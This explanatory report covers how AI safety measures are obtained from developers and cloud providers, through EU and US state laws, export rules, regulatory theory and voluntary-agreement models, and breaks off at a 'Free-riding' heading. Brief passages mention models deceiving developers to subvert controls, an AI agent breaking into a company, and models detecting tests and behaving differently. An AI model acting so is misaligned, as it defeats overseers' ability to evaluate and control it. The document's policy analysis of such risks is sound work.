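# How regulators obtain safety measures from AI developers and cloud providers that have no legal duty to take them

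## What must AI companies do by law, and what can authorities only ask for?

Governments obtain safety measures from AI companies by requiring them in law or by getting the companies to agree to them. The few laws written for the most capable AI models are recent, and they mostly require companies to publish documents and report accidents. Officials also want things that these laws leave out, such as access to a model before its release or a delay while they study it, and they need the company's agreement to get them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that most risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. Legal requirements have expanded since that report came out in February 2026, chiefly in American states.

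### Companies, duties and promises

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, rent out the computing power that developers use to train and run their models. Deployers use models in their own products or operations, as a bank does when it offers its customers a chatbot. Google does all three, and it can have a legal duty in one role that it does not have in another.

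A legal duty is an obligation in a statute, regulation or binding order that carries a legal penalty if a company breaches it. From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to a New York state office within 72 hours. Formal authority is a public body's legal power to command, prohibit, inspect or punish. The New York attorney general, for example, can sue a large developer that fails to make that report. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government, which itself carries no penalty. Six companies made one on 29 September 2026 when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pact on internal controls and outside audits. Six weeks later, the Associated Press (2026) noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

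### The public bodies

The main American testing body has no formal authority over developers. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, the administration directed it to reach voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for dangers such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, and act as the industry's main contact in government. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence".

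CAISSI cannot compel anyone, so it has to rely on its expertise and standing, but it is short of money and leadership. The Associated Press reported that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a similar account in October of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Some critics fear that politics will influence the test results. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and funds.

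The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models by agreement and has no statutory power of access. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises a binding law and can demand documents from developers, and the Commission can fine them.

In the United States, states hold most of the formal authority over frontier developers. California's developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Legislature (2025) bill analysis. New York has set up an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services. In California, New York and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can enforce its frontier AI law, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

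### The binding duties in December 2026

The European Union has the widest set. Its AI Act of 2024 obliges every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The heavier duties fall on models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

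- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. Under the timetable in the Act, the duties apply from August 2025 and the Commission can impose fines from August 2026. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

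California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the first American statute aimed at frontier models. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it requires advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections. Developers must report an incident within 15 days. They must also follow the frameworks they publish or face a civil penalty.

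New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 in a form quite different from the one Governor Hochul first signed. In December 2025 she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rewrite, Senate Bill 8828, as aligning the act with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

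The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Anyone who trains one must publish a basic report at release, with facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, decide on release, secure unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and handle risks from internal use of their models. They must summarise their risk assessments in the release report and generally send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. Penalties are up to $1 million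 for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

These are duties to describe, disclose and report. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and no official has to approve a model. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must have a current registration statement on file, but it only has to provide names, addresses, owners and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks, but the Act does not require developers to hand over a model for testing.

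The duty to report incidents is narrower than its name suggests. A "critical safety incident" in New York means one of four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by reference to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
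- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The theft of a developer's best model would not trigger the first item if the theft hurt nobody. An AI agent's break-in at another company would probably not trigger any of the four if it caused a few million dollars in damage and the agent did not deceive its own developer in the process. Officials who want to know about such events still have to ask.

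To prepare for the start date, New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois went further than California and New York with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act and their internal controls. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must pass conflict-of-interest checks, and neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Accounts differ on when the rest of the act applies.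 MultiState says most of it applies from 1 January 2027, whereas Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives that as the effective date but puts many of the substantive obligations in 2028.

The US federal government has no comparable statute. The closest measure is the executive order of 2 June 2026. Under it, developers may give the government access to certain models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident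 reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stronger state laws survive. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Democrats take over both chambers in January. The state duties are therefore the law for now, though Congress could still override or extend them.

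One binding federal rule reaches cloud providers. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world when the supplier knows they will serve a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already served such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. To show that they did not know of a forbidden use, chip suppliers must keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks.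 National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre's refusal to supply this information counts as a red flag.

The rule applies based on who rents the computing power, regardless of what kind of model the customer trains or how safely. Its legal basis is open to dispute. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had backed a bill to give it this power, apparently on the assumption that it needed one. The rule also deleted the export classification for AI model weights, a little-used federal control that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

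The United Kingdom has no general statute for frontier models either. Its data-protection and consumer laws apply to AI companies as they do to other companies, but don't give UK AISI the right to test a model.

### What remains a matter of consent

The table covers legal duties specific to AI or advanced computing. "Consent" means that authorities can ask, but no such law obliges the company to agree.

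| Measure | European Union | California, New York, Illinois | US federal | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and safety documents | Duty | Duty | Consent | Consent |
| Report of a serious incident | Duty | Duty, for severe cases | Consent | Consent |
| Independent audit | Consent | Duty in Illinois from 2028 | Consent | Consent |
| Government testing before release | No routine duty; the AI Office can demand access to evaluate a model | Consent | Consent | Consent |
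| Holding back a model | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Consent, beyond the developer's own framework | Consent | Consent |
| Security of model weights | General duty of adequate security | Duty to publish and follow own practices | Consent | Consent |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Consent | Consent | Needed in practice under the export rule; otherwise consent | Consent |
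| Help to officials during an incident | Duty to report and to answer information requests | Duty to report | Consent | Consent |

Some of the entries list a general duty that doesn't include the particular measure an official might want. A New York developer, for example, must describe how it secures its model weights and follow the practices it describes. If the state thinks those practices are too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service, it can only urge the company to strengthen them. Similarly, when an incident occurs, the state laws require only that the developer report it on time, but an official responding to an attack may need to talk to the developer's engineers, see its logs, or have a model shut down.

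### How free is a voluntary choice?

Even when companies have no legal duty to comply, some requests are harder to refuse than others. Requests under the June executive order are among the easiest to refuse, since a developer that declines to share a model breaks no rule. Pillsbury still calls the scheme "operationally consequential" and advises boards to decide whether to take part.

Companies sometimes take voluntary steps when an authority with other powers over them is watching. In November 2026 congressional committees were preparing to question Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, about sales to China, and Congress was considering stricter export controls. Lau and colleagues report that, before its chief executive was due to testify, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. The company had much to gain from appearing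 careful, though the timing does not prove that this was its motive.

An agency can also gain leverage from its place in government. CAISI can only ask for a model, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, which can require a licence simply by notifying a party that particular chips present an unacceptable risk of diversion. A company that CAISI approaches may have business pending with BIS, which gives it a reason to cooperate even if no official ever links the request to that business. This incentive is relevant to cases such as the request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

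Some requests are legally enforceable. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that does not comply.

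## Why is formal authority not enough, according to governance theory?

A fine from the European Commission does not repair a security flaw in an AI company's systems, and the Commission cannot order a company to repair a flaw that nobody has found. Scholars of regulation have studied these limits of legal power for decades, mostly in finance, environmental protection and international organisations. They explain why even a regulator with strong legal powers depends on the companies it regulates, and what an authority with weak powers can use instead.

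### Knowledge and power are scattered

Scholars call the usual picture of regulation "command and control": the state makes a legal rule and punishes whoever breaks it. Julia Black (2001), in *Decentring Regulation*, thinks that the picture is more of a caricature than an accurate description of any real system. Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, lists four failures that critics find in it:

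- instrument failure, when laws and penalties are too crude for the problem;
- information failure, when officials know too little to find the cause of a problem, design a remedy or notice a breach;
- implementation failure, when officials apply the rule badly;
- motivation failure, when companies don't much want to comply.

A larger fine helps when companies lack motivation, but it does little about the other failures. Officials may know even less if it makes companies more guarded with them.

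On what Black calls the "decentred" view, nobody has all the knowledge needed to solve a complex problem, although people often describe industry as having the knowledge that government needs. In the case of model weight theft, a developer knows which of its employees can copy the weights, its cloud provider knows who has logged in to the servers, and an intelligence agency may know which foreign service is trying to get in. An official with unlimited power to demand documents from the developer would still learn only what the developer knows.

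Power is also scattered, because professions, trade associations and large firms make and enforce their own rules, an arrangement described as "regulation in many rooms". Companies react to the state's rules in ways that officials did not intend, and governments and companies depend on each other to get anything done. Formal authority plays an "ambiguous role" in this account because much regulation happens without it. Black presents the decentred view as a composite of many writers' ideas, and says that probably none of them holds all of it. The view is a way of looking at regulation and does not show that governments can do without law.

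Two years later, Black (2003) turned the idea into a method in *Mapping the Contours of Contemporary Financial Services Regulation*, which suggests that regulators should think less about which tool to use and more about who can change the behaviour in question. They can then "enrol" those people and organisations, or bring them into the regulatory system. Black developed the idea with examples from British finance, both there and in *Enrolling actors in regulatory systems*. What an organisation can contribute depends on six resources: information, expertise, money, authority and legitimacy, organisational capacity, and strategic position, which chiefly means control over something the target needs. It also depends on whether the organisation is likely to use them for the public purpose.

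Black's examples show that a regulator can be strong in some of these resources and weak in others. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, had a strong strategic position because firms needed its permission to do investment business. It could also punish them or put pressure on them with more frequent inspections. It was weaker in expertise, partly because banks paid much more than it did. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, had expertise and respect but controlled nothing that governments needed, and it could rarely if ever get its standards adopted on its own. Its members still adopted them routinely, and countries outside the group did so under peer pressure.

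Testing bodies such as UK AISI resemble the Basel Committee more than the FSA. They can hope that companies will follow their advice because it is good. But they have less power than the Basel Committee, whose members are supervisors who can impose its standards on banks in their own countries. UK AISI would need a regulator or legislature to make companies follow its advice.

### What a testing body has to work with

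An older and simpler list of resources comes from the political scientist Christopher Hood, who published it in 1983 and later revised it with Helen Margetts. According to IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a guide from the International Public Policy Association, they argue that government has four basic tools for any problem:

- nodality, a position at the centre of social and information networks;
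- authority, the legal or official power to command or prohibit;
- treasure, meaning money and other things that it can exchange;
- organisation, its stock of people, skills, buildings and equipment.

CAISI, the American testing centre, has no authority over developers and too little treasure (money) to persuade anyone to delay a product. Its specialist staff give it organisation, though it may lose some of them to the White House.

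The remaining tool is nodality. A centre that tests models from several rival developers can compare their safeguards, which none of the developers can easily do. It can also pass on warnings from other parts of government. In a talk to a defence audience, Margetts (2015) described nodality as the cheapest of the four tools and the one that troubles citizens least.

A government has to work to keep this position. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024), a study of British politicians and journalists on social media, notes that governments used to have nodality almost automatically. As digital platforms have grown, citizens have also gained nodality, according to *How rediscovering nodality can improve democratic governance in a digital world* (2024). In frontier AI, governments hardly held this position to begin with, because the developers already had the models, the data on their use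 and many of the specialists.

A testing body can also lose influence quickly, because its resources depend on one another. If it loses staff, its tests get worse. Companies then have less reason to send it their models, and it learns less that is of interest to others. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, so foreign governments and business customers who might have acted on its findings have less reason to pay attention to it.

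### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of how regulators can combine persuasion and punishment. It arranges the steps a regulator can take against a company in a pyramid. At the base, the regulator explains, advises and persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning letter. It can then move up to civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of the company's licence, and at the tip it revokes the licence permanently. The pyramid narrows because a regulator should need each step less often than the one below it. A second pyramid, for whole industries, runs from self-regulation at the base to detailed commands and automatic punishment at the top.

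Persuasion comes first because it takes few resources and many companies are willing to comply. An inspector who begins with a prosecution can turn a cooperative company into a hostile one that hides information. But an unwilling company will listen to persuasion only if it expects something worse to follow. Sanctions also protect companies that cooperate, because a developer that delays a model for safety will be less ready to do so again if a rival refuses and takes its customers. The regulator also needs measures between persuasion and closure. If it can only close a company down, it will never do so over a late report, and the company knows this.

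Britain's Banking Code, one of Black's examples, worked this way. The banks' trade association wrote the code and a separate board enforced it, but the banks knew the FSA had reserve powers to take over if the code failed. Political scientists call the effect of a credible threat of law on voluntary behaviour the "shadow of hierarchy".

In AI, the European Union has a nearly full pyramid, from informal talks with the AI Office up to fines from the Commission. New York's pyramid is much lower, with a maximum penalty for a first violation of less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. CAISSI has only the base of a pyramid. If a developer turns it down, only another public body can impose a sanction, and CAISSI cannot promise or threaten that one will act.

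The pyramid also suits some harms better than others. It works through repeated encounters, in which a regulator notices a small breach, responds to it and watches what the company does next. That works well for late paperwork but not for the theft of model weights, because the developer can't recover what a thief has copied, and a later penalty doesn't protect the people the thief might harm. To guard against such an event, officials need the right precautions in place beforehand, and they may not know what those are.

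### Four ways to protect model weights

The pyramid mostly concerns a regulator and the companies it regulates. In *Orchestration* (2015), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl also include third parties. They classify governance by whether an authority deals with its target directly or through someone else, and by whether it has hard control or only soft influence.

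| | Hard control | Soft influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Hierarchy: the authority commands the company | Collaboration: the authority and the company work together by agreement |
| **Indirect** | Delegation: the authority empowers an agent and can dismiss it | Orchestration: the authority supports a willing intermediary that it cannot command |

Suppose an authority wants a developer to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service, which could otherwise copy the model without paying to train it.

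Under hierarchy, a law would set a security standard and inspectors would check that the developer met it. The nearest existing example is the developer's duty under EU law to keep a model and its infrastructure adequately secure. The word "adequately" leaves most of the choices to the developer, unless the AI Office knows enough to show that a particular defence is missing. A more exact rule would be easier to enforce, but it would go out of date sooner, and the developer's engineers might focus on the defences it listed and neglect others.

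Under collaboration, officials would work with the developer's security staff. An intelligence agency could explain how a foreign service had broken into similar companies and suggest letting fewer employees copy the weights. The developer has good reason to listen, since the weights are among its most valuable assets and it may not be able to get this information elsewhere. But its interest in preventing a theft is smaller than the public's, because it considers only its own losses and not the harm a thief could do to everyone else. If officials recommend measures that cost more than those losses justify, the developer can ignore the advice.

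Under delegation, the authority would appoint and pay a security company to inspect developers, give it the legal right to enter and examine their systems, and dismiss it if it did the job badly. Illinois's annual audits will be fairly close to this, except that the developer hires the auditor. The main danger is "agency slack", in which an agent is able to do the work but avoids effort or trouble by not looking hard. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes how many cities had this problem after they handed their water supply to private companies from the 1980s onwards. The contracts fixed the price and quality of the water, but many companies spent too little on maintenance, and many of the cities took the service back.

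Under orchestration, the authority would look for an organisation that already wants the weights to stay safe, such as a non-profit that writes security standards, an insurer that would have to pay out after a theft, or a cloud provider that holds the weights on its servers. The authority could give the standards group a grant, share intelligence with it and publicly endorse its standard. Developers might then adopt the standard because their customers and insurers asked about it. The authority could not command either the group or the developers. The main danger of this approach is that the intermediary is willing but not able to do the job. For example, the standards group may be unable to tell whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

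Authorities often mix these methods. A standard first written by a group that an authority supports can later become a contract term or a legal requirement. An authority that formally delegates a task may also have nobody else to give it to, so it has to persuade the agent to cooperate despite having the right to dismiss it.

### When orchestration works

An orchestrating authority first has to find an intermediary that shares enough of its goal to help voluntarily. It then supports the intermediary with money and other material help, or with guidance and endorsements that make others take the intermediary seriously. The authority can attach conditions to this support, which gives it some influence over what the intermediary does but no power to compel it.

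Abbott and colleagues expect authorities to choose this method when they lack legal power or money, or when other political actors could block a formal scheme. The World Health Organization, for example, set up networks to share information about disease outbreaks, even though some member states wanted to remain the only official source of such reports. The networks had already proved useful against SARS by the time those states learned of them, and the states approved them. An American agency that cannot get a statute through Congress may find the method attractive for the same reason.

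They also expect an authority that cares a great deal about a goal to insist on hard control and accept its drawbacks. If they are right, a government that describes AI as a grave danger but still relies on soft methods either cannot get hard control, thinks the drawbacks are too great, or is less worried than it sounds.

Whether orchestration succeeds depends on three conditions:

- Intermediaries exist that are both willing and capable. The more there are, the better the authority's chance of finding a good one.
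- The authority can tell which of them really share its goal. It cannot correct a bad choice by giving orders later.
- The task does not require the intermediary to risk heavy losses. Italian states in the Renaissance relied on mercenary captains, the *condottieri*, and found that they could not make them fight a battle that might cost them their lives or their livelihood.

A security laboratory that earns its income from a few AI developers has a financial reason not to report that the largest of them is careless.

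Most of the evidence comes from international organisations. According to the description of *International Organizations as Orchestrators*, the volume in which the four-way scheme appeared, the case studies found that orchestration is pervasive and broadly confirmed the book's hypotheses. Those hypotheses are largely about when organisations turn to orchestration, so the studies are better evidence of why officials choose it than of how well it works on a rich and unwilling company.

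### Competence against control

An authority would like its intermediaries to be both competent and easy to control. Abbott and his co-authors argued in later work that it usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Rittberger (2024), in *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, describes this dilemma as inherent in indirect governance. A highly competent intermediary can resist instructions because it knows more than the authority and is hard to replace. If the authority tightens its control, it may destroy the independence that made the intermediary useful.

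Weapons contracts illustrate the first difficulty. Governments rarely cancel them when they run late and over budget, because changing suppliers would be expensive and embarrassing. Central banks illustrate the drawback of control, because people believe a promise of low inflation only if the government cannot easily overrule the bank. An authority can also weaken its control over an organization by supporting it. After the European single market began in 1992, governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions. The banks then depended less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many of the large ones lobbied to move their supervision from national authorities to the European level.

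To check the security of model weights, an authority would want testers who can imitate an attack by a national intelligence service, and few organisations can do that well. An authority that relies on one of them has to accept its terms, which might include keeping the results from the public. If it chooses a more obedient company with weaker testers, it may receive every report on time, but the testers may miss a flaw that a foreign service would use.

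### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

Orchestration requires intermediaries that share the public goal, but in AI many of the possible intermediaries are paid by the companies they would monitor. Auditors want to keep their clients, and cloud providers want developers to rent more computing power. An insurer wants to avoid claims, but it has no financial reason to care about damage above its policy limit, and the worst AI accidents would exceed that limit.

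Black described a similar conflict at Britain's investment exchanges, which had long policed their own members. When rival trading systems appeared, regulators worried that commercial pressure would make the exchanges less willing to regulate disinterestedly. Members that ran their own trading systems were also reportedly less willing to cooperate with a competitor.

Regulators can create new problems when they enrol an organisation. In 2002 the FSA criticised a credit rating agency for including the FSA's risk score in its rating of a firm. The agency had treated the score as a sign of financial weakness, but it also reflected how much harm the firm's failure would do, so a large, healthy firm could have a high score. An insurer could make a similar mistake with a government's AI tests, for example by treating a good result on biological weapons as evidence that a company's weights were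 secure.

Authorities also need expertise of their own to choose intermediaries and judge their work. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that all oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and that this assumption weakens as AI systems become more capable than the people checking them. Some recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it, so even full access to a model may not show how it will behave in use. Rost compares six governance arrangements, but he made all the ratings himself and acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The problem with tests, however, does not depend on his ratings. It also makes Black's point about scattered knowledge more troubling, because an authority can only borrow expertise that a company or laboratory has.

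Black notes that Australian and British government guides from around 2000 suggested not using self-regulation for activities that pose particularly high risks or attract great public interest. Orchestration can also fail. When willing intermediaries cannot do the job, it can become what Abbott and colleagues call "whitewashing", in which an authority appears to govern but does nothing useful.

### What it takes to build the conditions

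Defenders of orchestration can reply that an authority doesn't have to accept intermediaries as they are, since its support is meant to make them stronger. Abbott and colleagues add that where delegation is not practical, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all, and by that standard even a fairly ineffective scheme may be the best one available. This defence is fair as long as the scheme does not become a reason for legislators to do nothing.

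Hiring experts is expensive. The FSA hired better staff when investment banks were cutting jobs, but an AI authority cannot count on similar luck while developers compete for the same people. It has to pay more or offer work that specialists cannot do elsewhere. UK AISI is evidence that a government can build a testing body without giving it statutory powers, but UK AISI has far more money than CAISSI.

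Independent intermediaries need an income that does not depend on pleasing developers. A government can pay them, but they may then become too dependent on it. It can also create demand for their work by requiring audits, as Illinois has done. Developers will still choose their own auditors, so the state also needs enough competent firms in the market that it can disqualify a bad one without causing a shortage.

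Outside support cannot fix every weakness in an organisation. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors backed multi-ethnic groups that worked for reconciliation. The groups shared the donors' aims, but people on every side despised them for refusing to take sides, and the donors could have made them more popular only by encouraging them to take a side. An AI testing organisation could have a similar problem if it needs a government's endorsement to get developers' attention but loses their trust by accepting it.

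An authority also has to be able to correct its mistakes. Black points out in *The Role of Third Parties in Regulatory Systems* that third parties expand a regulator's capacity but can also make it dependent on them. British regulators had this problem with the exchanges. Under the Financial Services Act of 1986, the exchanges policed their own markets while the Securities and Investments Board, the FSA's predecessor, oversaw the wider system. When critics complained that the exchanges were slow to deal with market manipulation and other problems, people expected the board to step in, but it had no legal power to make the exchanges act differently. Parliament gave the FSA that power only in 2000.

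## Why would a company agree, and what happened in other industries?

A public body that cannot give orders must either offer a company something it wants or rely on the company's fear of something worse. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from environmental policy, where regulators have long used voluntary programmes. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and industry groups started 42 such programmes at the federal level from 1988 onwards, according to Mazurek, in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*. By 1998 more than 7,000 companies and other organisations had joined one.

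### The motives for agreeing

Companies often agree to a measure because they expect a more costly law if they refuse. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, note that a company may also hope to shape the law. For example, if a developer already publishes a safety framework, legislators may copy its format, which leaves the developer with little to change.

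A company may also agree because some customers, investors and employees prefer responsible companies. A hospital choosing between two AI models may want the one that an outside laboratory has tested, and a safety researcher with several job offers may turn down a developer with a careless reputation. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) lists a better reputation among the benefits of joining, along with technical or financial help from regulators and a share in what other participants learn. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) adds that a company can develop new skills before its competitors do.

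Agreeing can also protect a company in court. After an accident, a member of an industry scheme can argue that it followed accepted practice and so was not negligent. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compare this protection to insurance. They point out that it works only while outsiders find it hard to see how well each member performs, so it can attract companies that intend to do very little.

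Companies in the same industry also share some risks. In polls around 1990, most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so an accident at one company hurt every company. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

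Finally, a company may want goodwill from an authority it will deal with again. The EPA made this exchange explicit in its Performance Track programme, which offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits (Innes and Sam 2008). A company can hope for similar favours even when nobody has promised them. AI developers and chip makers have this incentive in their dealings with the US Commerce Department.

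### A model of the bargain

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli analysed the first of these motives in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, one regulator proposes a voluntary measure to one company while a legislature might impose a mandatory one.

Call the voluntary measure *v* and the mandated measure *m*. If the company refuses *v*, the legislature imposes *m* with probability *p*. Otherwise it does nothing and the company pays nothing. Refusing therefore costs the company *p* times the cost of *m* on average, and it accepts the voluntary measure if

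cost of *v* ≤ *p* × cost of *m*.

The authority makes the same comparison with public benefits, counted after subtracting the costs. It accepts the voluntary measure if

net benefit of *v* ≥ *p* × net benefit of *m*.

Suppose the mandated measure would cost a developer $100 million. If the developer thinks a law has a 30% chance of passing, it will accept a voluntary measure that costs up to $30 million, but if it puts the chance at 5%, it will accept only $5 million. It would therefore agree to delay a model's release at a cost of $20 million in lost sales in the first case but not in the second, even though the request and the danger are the same. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the effect that the likelihood of a law has on what the developer will accept. An official can strengthen this effect by making a law more likely or by making the expected law more expensive for the developer.

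With a 30% threat, a regulator can obtain more than 30% of the protection, because companies can start with the cheapest precautions. Suppose costs rise with the square of the level of protection, so half of the mandated level costs only a quarter as much. The developer would then accept up to 55% of the mandated level when *p* is 0.3, and up to 22% when *p* is 0.05. If full protection is worth $200 million to the public before costs, and partial protection proportionately less, the authority should accept anything above about 16% when *p* is 0.3 and 3% when *p* is 0.05. The two sides can settle anywhere between these limits, depending on which negotiates better.

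Both sides gain from such a deal because each gets a certain, moderate outcome instead of a gamble. The authority also saves the effort of getting a law passed. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), an earlier version of the work, finds that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is only one company. It also finds that a strong enough threat can produce the ideal level of protection, though it may not. A voluntary measure can be cheaper than a mandated one because the company chooses how to carry it out. If the developer could provide the full mandated protection for $70 million by its own methods, a 70% chance of legislation would be enough to make it agree.

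The other motives fit into the same model. A developer that would gain $15 million in extra sales from a voluntary safety test will accept a cost of up to $45 million when *p* is 0.3 and $20 million when *p* is 0.05. (This assumes that it would not get the extra sales if a law required every company to take the test.) When *p* is 0.05, the extra sales account for three quarters of what the developer is willing to spend. An authority with little prospect of a law should look for measures that companies can profit from, such as a test result they can show to customers.

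### What the simple model leaves out

Segerson and Miceli treat *p* as fixed, but companies can lower it. They can lobby against the law. They can also adopt some safety measures before anyone asks, which makes the law seem less necessary. In the example above, a developer that voluntarily provides half of the mandated protection spends $25 million. This delivers three quarters of the net benefit that the law would bring, so the authority has much less reason to put time and political effort into passing it.

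Fleckinger and Glachant show that a company's early voluntary action can leave the public worse off. In their model, a company first decides how much to do unprompted, then negotiates with the regulator, and faces legislation if the talks fail. Its early effort makes the regulator fight less hard for a law, which weakens the threat of legislation and lets the company hold out for a weaker agreement. When the regulator can only legislate, the early effort is good for the public. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing, the effort makes no difference to public welfare. An official should therefore welcome a developer's voluntary safety measure but should not ease the pressure for a law in return.

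The simple model also assumes that a company does what it agrees to do. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) drops this assumption, because most such agreements are not legally binding, and assumes that the company can lobby the legislature. Under these conditions, an agreement never achieves the best level of protection for society. Legislators may also lose interest in passing a law once a company has signed an agreement, and without the threat that persuaded it to sign, the company has less reason to comply.

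Some evidence suggests that companies respond to the threat of regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* used membership in conservation groups to measure how likely regulation was in the United States, and found that companies cut their toxic releases where the threat was greater. But people who join conservation groups are also customers, neighbours and potential plaintiffs, so the measure may partly capture companies' other motives.

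### Free-riding

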